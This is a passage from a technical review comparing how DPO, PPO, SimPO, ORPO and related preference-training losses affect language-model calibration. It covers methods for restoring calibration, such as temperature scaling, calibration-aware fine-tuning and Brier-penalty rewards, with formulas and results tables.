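| SimPO | 60.1% | 0.106 | 70.7% |
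| ORPO | 59.4% | 0.108 | 70.2% |

It isn't clear which test the ECE figures come from. The accuracy figures are for GSM8K, and a separate experiment on the same benchmark gives the same ECE for DPO. But another table in the paper lists the SFT and DPO values as averages across tasks.

In either case, the gaps are too small to interpret. If one model is right and the other wrong on one in five of GSM8K's 1,319 questions, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 1.2 points, and the standard error of a difference in ECE is unlikely to be much smaller. If the figures are averages over the four tasks scored by correctness, the standard error is about 0.7 points. The largest gap between any two preference methods is also 0.7 points, between DPO and ORPO. Abas and colleagues trained each model with three random seeds but do not report how much these scores varied across seeds.

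The paper concludes that calibration is worse without a reference model, since SimPO and ORPO, which don't use one, have the highest ECE of the five preference methods. Lower accuracy can't explain this, because both are more accurate than DPO. Their estimated average confidence is 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than DPO's, but the estimates come from an outside verifier and may not reflect the models' own confidence.

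The choice of beta may have hidden real differences between the losses. Abas and colleagues use a beta of 2 for their own variant of DPO. If they used the same value for ordinary DPO, its optimum would turn a 60% preference into only 55%, so there would be little sharpening for IPO to prevent.

Training on mistaken labels would be a better test, because IPO and KTO should tolerate them better than DPO does. Abas and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in some of their training pairs, but they report results only for DPO and their own method. With 30% of pairs swapped, DPO's ECE on GSM8K rose from 0.101 to 0.162. Its accuracy fell from 58.7% to 42.1%, which could account for the whole increase in ECE.

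### SimPO makes more errors but not more confident ones

Huang and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO on their much larger set of 22,267 factual questions. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with each loss for one epoch on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs, using a $\gamma$ of 1 for SimPO. As before, a confident error is a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.95. Average confidence and the share of errors that are confident are calculated from the published figures.

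| Mistral-7B | Before training | After DPO | After SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47.8% | 47.1% | 45.4% |
| ECE | 0.357 | 0.378 | 0.390 |
| Average confidence | 83.5% | 84.9% | 84.4% |
| Confident errors | 1,615 | 1,641 | 1,687 |
| Confident errors as a share of all errors | 13.9% | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Entropy of the first token | 0.907 | 0.796 | 0.986 |

SimPO had the highest ECE of the methods Huang and colleagues tested, and they describe its overconfidence as the most severe. However, most of its ECE increase came from lost accuracy, and DPO raised average confidence more. SimPO raised ECE by 3.3 points, of which 2.4 came from lost accuracy and 0.9 from higher confidence. DPO raised it by 2.1 points, of which 0.7 came from lost accuracy and 1.4 from higher confidence.

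The count of confident errors is misleading for the same reason. SimPO has 46 more than DPO, but it also has about 380 more errors overall, and the share of errors made with high confidence is the same in all three models. First-token entropy even rose after SimPO, meaning the model became less certain about how to begin its answers.

A gap of 46 confident errors is also small compared with the effect of DPO's settings. Lowering beta from 0.20 to 0.05 raised DPO's count from 1,595 to 1,701. Two DPO runs with apparently identical settings gave 1,630 and 1,641.

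The drop in accuracy is too large for the choice of test questions to explain. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the missing reference model. This is plausible because SimPO's loss has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. But they tested only one SimPO run, and using the same training settings for both losses doesn't guarantee that both models moved equally far from the starting model. A SimPO run with a lower learning rate might have preserved more accuracy.

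### Indirect evidence from the diversity of responses

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, trained PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO versions of the same LLaMA-7B SFT model. They measured how much 16 responses to the same prompt differed, but didn't measure calibration. A model that concentrates its probability on fewer outputs should give more similar responses.

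On a measure that compares the meaning of responses, models trained with PPO, DPO and KTO gave less diverse responses than the SFT model, but the ORPO model did not. This fits the prediction that ORPO sharpens the output distribution less than DPO does. However, the methods scored about the same when Janiak and colleagues averaged three measures of diversity.

The ORPO model may also have kept its diversity because training changed it less. The SFT model complied with 91% of one set of harmful requests, the ORPO model with 46%, the KTO model with 34%, and the DPO and PPO models with about 2% each. If ORPO training had continued until the model refused as often as the DPO model, its diversity might have fallen too.

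Janiak and colleagues also found that raising the sampling temperature from 0.1 to 1.0, which makes a model choose less probable tokens more often, didn't make answers less factual. They suggest that preference-trained models are so overconfident that the extra randomness hardly matters, but they didn't measure confidence to test this.

### Replacing the KL penalty

The f-DPO method from *Beyond Reverse KL* keeps DPO's logistic loss but changes how it measures distance from the reference model. The usual penalty, called reverse KL, averages over responses from the trained model, so the model can abandon many of the reference model's responses at little cost. Forward KL averages over the reference model's responses instead, which makes abandoning any of them expensive. Both belong to a family called f-divergences:

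$$D_f=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[f(u)\big],\qquad u=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Different functions $f$ give different measures of distance. With $u_w$ and $u_l$ as the ratios for the chosen and rejected responses and $f'$ as the derivative of $f$, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{f\text{-DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(u_w)-\beta f'(u_l)\big)\big]$$

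For reverse KL, $f'(u)$ is $\log u+1$, and the formula reduces to ordinary DPO. For forward KL, $f'(u)$ is $-1/u$, whose magnitude grows quickly as a response becomes less probable, so a modest fall in the rejected response's probability is enough to make the loss small.

The second column below shows how many times less probable the rejected response must become for $\sigma$ to reach 0.9, if beta is 0.1 and the chosen response's probability doesn't change. The last two columns show measurements from Pythia 2.8B after training on HH-RLHF. The alpha-divergences lie between reverse KL (alpha 0) and forward KL (alpha 1). Jensen–Shannon is a symmetric measure based on the average of the two distributions.

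| Divergence | Required fall in the rejected response | Accuracy on preferences | Entropy of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | 3.5 billion times | 67.2% | 12.25 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 7 billion times | 66.8% | 12.31 |
| Alpha 0.3 | 860 times | 59.8% | 12.85 |
| Alpha 0.5 | 144 times | 61.7% | 12.90 |
| Alpha 0.7 | 54 times | 57.4% | 12.98 |
| Forward KL | 23 times | 54.3% | 13.01 |

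Except for the close pair at the top, the model's responses are more varied when the required change is smaller. But the penalties that preserve the most variety also reduce accuracy the most. With forward KL, the model predicted people's preferences only slightly better than chance. Less sharpening may therefore be partly a result of the model learning less from the data.

The paper also proves that a model's calibration can't get much worse if the model stays close enough to its starting point. For any strictly convex $f$,

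$$\mathrm{ECE}(\pi_\theta)-\mathrm{ECE}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\psi_f(D_f)\big]$$

where $\psi_f$ is a function that shrinks to zero as the divergence does. The KL limit given earlier is one case of this. For the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the right-hand side is the average of $4\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{JS}}}$, which reaches 1 at a divergence of only 0.03, so this version is also too loose to be of practical use.

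The theorem doesn't depend on the training method, so it applies to IPO, KTO, SimPO, ORPO and PPO. It suggests that how far a method moves the model may matter more than which loss it uses. But the theorem gives only a loose upper limit, so it can't show that calibration worsens as the model moves further.

The 2023 Pythia calibration experiment covered all these penalties and supports the same conclusion, since a larger beta limited the rise in ECE. But it tested predictions of people's preferences, so it doesn't show which penalty best preserves calibration on factual questions.

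### What Cal-DPO calibrates

Cal-DPO, the method that kept chosen responses from losing probability, is not a remedy for overconfidence, despite its full name of "calibrated direct preference optimization". Xiao and colleagues call an implicit reward calibrated if it has the same scale as the true reward $r$:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}$$

They distinguish this explicitly from calibration in the sense of confidence that matches correctness. Since preference data contain no true rewards, they assign 1/2 to every chosen response and −1/2 to every rejected one. The loss on a pair is then

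$$-\log\sigma(\Delta)+\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The squared terms, which pull each response toward its own target, also keep the best margin finite, though at 1 it is twice IPO's.

A model can meet this definition exactly and still be badly overconfident. Solving the definition for $\pi_\theta$ gives $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. This has the same form as the optimum that DPO and PPO share, and it sharpens preferences in the same way.

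Short answers could fare even worse. With a beta of 0.1, the target requires the chosen response to become about 150 times as probable as before. An answer that starts at 50% probability can at most double, so the squared term keeps pushing it toward 100%. Whether this harms calibration depends on how often the chosen answers are right and on how the push affects answers to other questions.

SLiC, or sequence likelihood calibration, is another offline method with a misleading name. It adjusts how the model ranks responses by likelihood, but it doesn't compare confidence with accuracy. In the version that *3D-Properties* describes, the loss pushes the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses apart until the chosen one leads by a fixed amount, and it includes an SFT term for the chosen response.

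## Can calibration be restored, and does the answer depend on the training method?

Researchers can often restore calibration, at least on questions similar to those they used for the repair. Nobody seems to know whether repairs work better after DPO or PPO; a limited search found no study that applied the same repair to matched models. In the closest comparison, the DPO model improved more, but its repair trained it more directly on confidence scores.

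Whether rescaling works is also evidence of how training affected the model's confidence. If rescaling is enough to make the confidence useful, training exaggerated the numbers but kept the ranking of answers. If the ranking is poor, rescaling can't fix it, and the model has to learn more about which of its answers are right.

### Rescaling confidence

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant $T$, the temperature, before converting the logits into probabilities:

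$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of option $i$. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence. With two options and a temperature of 2, for example, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%. Researchers choose the temperature using questions with known answers and leave the model unchanged.

Temperature scaling doesn't change which option is most probable, so accuracy stays the same. On two-option questions, it also preserves the ranking of questions by confidence, so AUROC doesn't change. With more options, a few questions can swap places in that ranking. Suppose a model gives the options of one question probabilities of 0.64, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.12, and those of another 0.60, 0.40, 0 and 0. At a temperature of 2, confidence in the top option falls to 0.43 on the first question and 0.55 on the second.

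Temperature scaling exactly reverses uniform sharpening. In the earlier two-option example, the optimum at a beta of 0.1 raised the model's odds to the eleventh power, which turned a confidence of 70% into more than 99.9%. A temperature of 11 would bring it back to 70%.

A low ECE after rescaling doesn't prove that the ranking survived. To check the ranking, we need the AUROC before and after preference training.

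### Fine-tuning on known answers

The 2025 paper by Xiao and colleagues compares temperature scaling with calibration-aware fine-tuning, which further trains the finished model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The full loss is

$$-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+\lambda\,D\big(p(x),\,\mathrm{conf}_\theta(x)\big)$$

where $y$ is the correct letter, $\mathrm{conf}_\theta(x)$ is the model's probabilities for the four letters, and $D$ is the squared distance from a target $p(x)$. To set the target, the algorithm sorts the questions into bins by confidence and measures accuracy in each bin. That accuracy becomes the target for the model's top answer. The algorithm then updates the model and repeats both steps.

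The second term made little difference, so the reported version sets $\lambda$ to zero, which leaves ordinary SFT on answer letters. SFT also improved ECE and AUROC in the experiment by Xie and colleagues, which started from a model already trained with GRPO.

On the DPO-trained Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B, temperature scaling cut ECE from 0.1953 to 0.1126, while fine-tuning cut it to 0.0239 and raised accuracy from 62.3% to 64.1%. A year later, *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, which shares several authors with the first paper, tested both repairs on the same four models and found that temperature scaling worked better. The table shows ECE when the repair and the test used the same kinds of questions.

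| Model | Temperature scaling, 2025 paper | Fine-tuning, 2025 paper | Temperature scaling, 2026 paper | Fine-tuning, 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.1126 | 0.0239 | 0.0224 | 0.2408 |
| OLMo 2-7B | 0.0665 | 0.0544 | 0.0587 | 0.2374 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0802 | 0.0651 | 0.0560 | 0.2450 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.0598 | 0.0379 | 0.0294 | 0.2389 |

Temperature scaling could probably have done better on the Tulu model than the 2025 result shows. A single temperature can lower an overconfident model's average confidence until it equals accuracy, so an error of 11 points suggests a poorly chosen temperature. The fine-tuning runs in the 2026 paper may have fitted their training questions too closely. They raised accuracy by 5 to 12 points, compared with 1 to 4 points in 2025, and repeated SFT on a single answer per question keeps pushing the model's probability for that answer toward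 1.

If the 2026 figures are right, rescaling can correct most of the calibration error in these models. It worked about as well on the three preference-trained models as on Vicuna, which had only SFT. But neither paper reports AUROC or includes a PPO model.

The right temperature also depends on the questions. In the 2026 paper, a temperature fitted on Alpaca's general instructions lowered ECE on multiple-choice questions for OLMo and Mistral but raised it from 0.1784 to 0.2513 for Tulu. The paper's own method, CALM, adjusts the model together with a separate temperature for each token. It increases the entropy of the model's predictions while keeping the loss on training answers low. In the same test, CALM lowered Tulu's ECE to 0.1050 and Mistral's from 0.3351 to 0.0822, although Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%.

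The calibration methods carried over less well to free-form answers. With training on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA, CALM lowered average ECE across the four models from 0.085 to 0.067, but calibration-aware fine-tuning raised it to 0.111.

### Calibratable and non-calibratable models

Xiao and colleagues offer a theory of when fine-tuning can restore calibration. They define a target model as the most accurate model with an ECE of zero. Models less accurate than the target are in the "calibratable regime", where ECE can reach zero without any loss of accuracy, while more accurate models are in the "non-calibratable regime", where some calibration error must remain. This error needn't be large, because they show that classwise ECE can be kept to at most twice the difference in accuracy. For example, if the target is right 60% of the time, a model with 65% accuracy can have a classwise ECE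 of 10 points or less.

They place preference-trained models in the calibratable regime because fine-tuning improved their calibration without making them less accurate. To illustrate the other regime, they also trained the models to predict the text of the questions. Tulu's accuracy rose to 83.4%, but its ECE was 0.0897 even with the calibration term on. On ARC-Challenge, which wasn't in the training data, it was only 1.8 points more accurate than the original model.

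Any model that beats chance could reach a confidence ECE of zero without changing its answers, by giving each one a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy. The threshold therefore can't be a general limit on calibration, and the non-calibratable regime must reflect what a particular network can learn with a particular training method. Xiao and colleagues don't establish where the threshold lies or which training methods push a model past it.

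### The same repair built into PPO and DPO

Leng and colleagues developed two repairs for PPO and one for DPO. None of them needs to know which answers are correct. The first PPO repair retrains the reward model to remove its preference for high confidence scores. It takes existing preference pairs and adds a random high score $h$ or low score $l$ to each response. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(y_w,h)-r_\phi(y_w,l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(y_l,l)-r_\phi(y_l,h)\big)$$

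with the prompt left out for brevity. The reward model learns to prefer high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones.

The second PPO repair keeps the original reward model and changes the reward during training. The code removes the confidence score from the response, computes the reward $\hat r$ of what remains, and compares it with a running average $\bar r$ of recent rewards:

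$$r=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If a response scores one point above average, stating 0.9 adds 0.8 to its reward. If it scores one point below average, stating 0.9 subtracts 0.8.

Neither repair specifically rewards accurate probabilities. The adjustment in the second formula is linear in the stated confidence $s$, so a model maximizes its reward by stating full confidence when a response is likely to score above the average and zero confidence otherwise. In addition, responses that the reward model scores highly may be wrong.

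For DPO, Leng and colleagues added the reward-model loss above to the ordinary DPO loss, with implicit rewards in place of $r_\phi$. They applied this "calibrated DPO" to the public Mistral-7B DPO checkpoint described earlier. As a control, they trained the same checkpoint further with ordinary DPO on the calibration data, without the confidence terms. The table shows ECE for direct answers, and the last two rows are averages over the six datasets.

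| Mistral-7B | PPO | PPO, retrained reward model | PPO, adjusted reward | DPO | DPO, more data | Calibrated DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.816 | 0.870 | 0.806 | 0.677 |
| SciQ | 0.097 | 0.011 | 0.040 | 0.085 | 0.015 | 0.097 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.177 | 0.116 | 0.131 | 0.177 | 0.116 | 0.051 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.334 | 0.245 | 0.268 | 0.291 | 0.212 | 0.104 |
| Object Counting | 0.501 | 0.425 | 0.495 | 0.515 | 0.434 | 0.396 |
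| Professional Knowledge | 0.430 | 0.372 | 0.369 | 0.432 | 0.365 | 0.257 |
| Average ECE | 0.401 | 0.328 | 0.353 | 0.395 | 0.325 | 0.264 |
| Average AUROC | 0.540 | 0.516 | 0.539 | 0.553 | 0.541 | 0.609 |

Calibrated DPO lowered average ECE by 13.1 points, compared with 7.4 points for the better PPO repair. But 7.0 of those 13.1 points came from the additional ordinary DPO training. The confidence terms contributed the other 6.1 points and the whole gain in AUROC. The PPO repairs lowered ECE without improving AUROC, so the models' stated confidence was lower but no better at distinguishing correct answers from errors.

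Calibrated DPO's advantage was larger when the models reasoned before answering. On GSM8K, PPO's AUROC rose from 0.523 to 0.597 with the retrained reward model, while DPO's rose from 0.525 to 0.718 with the confidence terms.

The two routes used the confidence examples differently, so this doesn't show that damage from DPO is easier to repair. Calibrated DPO trained the language model on responses with high and low scores. With PPO, only the reward model saw those examples, and the language model then learned from its own scores. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that on-policy training can learn only from confidence values that the model samples. A model that almost always writes 9 or 10 gives PPO few chances to reward a 3.

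The runs also started from different points. Calibrated DPO started from a model already trained with DPO, whereas the PPO repairs started from the SFT model and replaced ordinary PPO. A fairer test would train a finished PPO model and a finished DPO model on the same confidence examples.

Which of the two PPO repairs works better also depends on the model. Retraining the reward model gave the lower ECE on five of six datasets for Mistral-7B, but adjusting the reward gave the lower ECE on five of six for Llama3-8B.

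### A calibration term for every token

The capped version of DPO tested by Huang and colleagues limits the preference margin but doesn't use correctness. Parikh, Panchal and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, instead add a term to DPO that compares the model's prediction at each token with the token that actually comes next. For a chosen response, the term is

$$\tilde z\,(1-c)+(1-\tilde z)\,c,\qquad \tilde z=\sigma(p_{\text{next}}-p_{\text{other}})$$

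Here $c$ is the probability of the model's top token, $p_{\text{next}}$ is the probability of the actual next token, and $p_{\text{other}}$ is the highest probability of any other token. The value $\tilde z$ is a proxy for the chance that the model's prediction is right. For a rejected response, $1-\tilde z$ replaces $\tilde z$.

This term doesn't match confidence to the chance of being right, although the paper presents it that way. If a prediction is right 70% of the time, the term equals $0.7-0.4c$, where $c$ is the model's confidence, so it is lowest when confidence is 100%. The term pushes confidence up where the model usually predicts the next token correctly and down where the model is usually wrong, so it may help separate right predictions from wrong ones without giving accurate probabilities.

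Parikh and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-4B with five datasets, reading confidence from the answer label after the model had reasoned. Average ECE was 25.1 points after SFT, 25.0 after DPO and 21.2 with the new term, and average accuracy hardly changed. Since DPO barely changed average ECE, the term mostly reduced overconfidence already present after SFT.

These results don't show whether simple rescaling would have worked as well. Parikh and colleagues applied temperature scaling only to the SFT model, and its accuracy changed on every dataset, so the temperature must have affected both the answers and the confidence scores.

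The new term also gave the lowest ECE on all five datasets when the models were trained on MMLU instead. But accuracy in that test was only 30% on a dataset with two options and 17% on one with four. Both are below chance, so many responses probably lacked a valid answer, which makes the ECE results hard to interpret.

### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Reinforcement learning can also include calibration in the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked a model for an answer and a stated probability $q$ that the answer was correct, then subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

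$$R=o-(q-o)^2$$

where $o$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the average reward is highest when $q=p$, and it then equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true chance.

A logarithmic penalty works when the model only predicts an outcome, as in the experiments by Bereket and Leskovec. When the model also chooses the answer, the penalty can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than a sincere one. If a correct answer earns 1 point before the penalty, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and states a confidence of 0.5 earns an average of $0.5+\ln 0.5$, or −0.19. A model that gives a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

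With the Brier penalty, correct and wrong answers earn the same reward when confidence is zero. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) argues that this overlap can make training unstable and proposes a reward that always scores correct answers higher than wrong ones.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a modified version of GRPO on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from several passages. They removed some of the relevant passages so that the model would often lack information. The other-tasks columns are averages over six datasets that weren't used in training.

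| Reward and source of confidence | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, answer-token confidence | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Correctness only, separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty, stated confidence | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

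The Brier penalty nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA, with accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 63.0% under the ordinary reward. Calibration improved less on the other tasks, but ECE was still lower than the base model's 0.40.

The second row shows that the damage can depend on how researchers read confidence. After ordinary reinforcement learning, stated confidence was useless for finding errors, but answer-token confidence had the highest AUROC in the table on HotpotQA. On the other tasks its AUROC was 0.60, better than the same model's stated confidence but below the 0.68 of the model trained with the Brier penalty. Answer-token confidence had a poor ECE because its values were too high, a kind of error that rescaling can fix.

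That wasn't true in a parallel experiment on math problems. Answer-token confidence had an AUROC of only 0.52, so rescaling couldn't have made it useful. A separate classifier that read the problem and the solution reached 0.78, so the solutions still contained clues to their correctness.

These experiments used answers that a program could check and had no KL penalty. Ordinary PPO-based RLHF has no correctness labels, so adding a Brier penalty would require them for at least some prompts. Damani and colleagues didn't test the Brier penalty on a model that PPO or DPO had already made overconfident.

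### Choosing DPO to improve calibration

DPO can itself be used to restore calibration. Liu and Wang (*Think Through Uncertainty*, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to break long answers into separate claims and state a confidence for each. They first tried to improve accuracy and calibration together, using GRPO with a Brier term in the reward. About 95% of the confidence scores ended up above 0.9, because correct claims increasingly outnumbered wrong ones during training.

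Liu and Wang then trained calibration separately, using DPO. GRPO compares whole responses, which contain different claims, so differences in reward mostly reflect which claims are true. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes that standard GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it can't single out one badly judged confidence score. Liu and Wang instead built DPO pairs in which both responses made the same claims. To produce the chosen response, they used a fact-checking system to identify claims with unsuitable confidence and a larger model to correct the scores and the reasoning behind them.

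They tested DPO and GRPO from the same checkpoint on FactBench, a benchmark of factual claims in long answers:

| Calibration stage | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| GRPO with a weighted Brier reward | 78.5% | 0.136 | 0.197 | 0.602 |
| DPO on corrected confidence | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |

DPO improved the ranking of claims, while GRPO did better on ECE and the Brier score. Liu and Wang prefer DPO because they give more weight to AUROC, which measures this ranking. Their reason is that a model can get a good ECE by always stating its average accuracy. GRPO's result is better for a user who wants 80% confidence to mean 80% accuracy.

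A final stage used GRPO to improve factual accuracy but excluded the confidence scores and the reasoning about them from the update. Accuracy rose to 84.4%, ECE fell to 0.136 and AUROC rose to 0.667. So further reinforcement learning needn't make stated confidence less reliable if it doesn't directly train the confidence scores or the reasoning about them.

Training with the DPO loss on ordinary preference pairs can make a model overconfident, but here the same loss improved the model's ranking of claims, which suggests that the content of the pairs matters a great deal. The comparison with GRPO is less clear because the DPO model also learned from confidence reasoning written by a larger model, which may explain some of its advantage.
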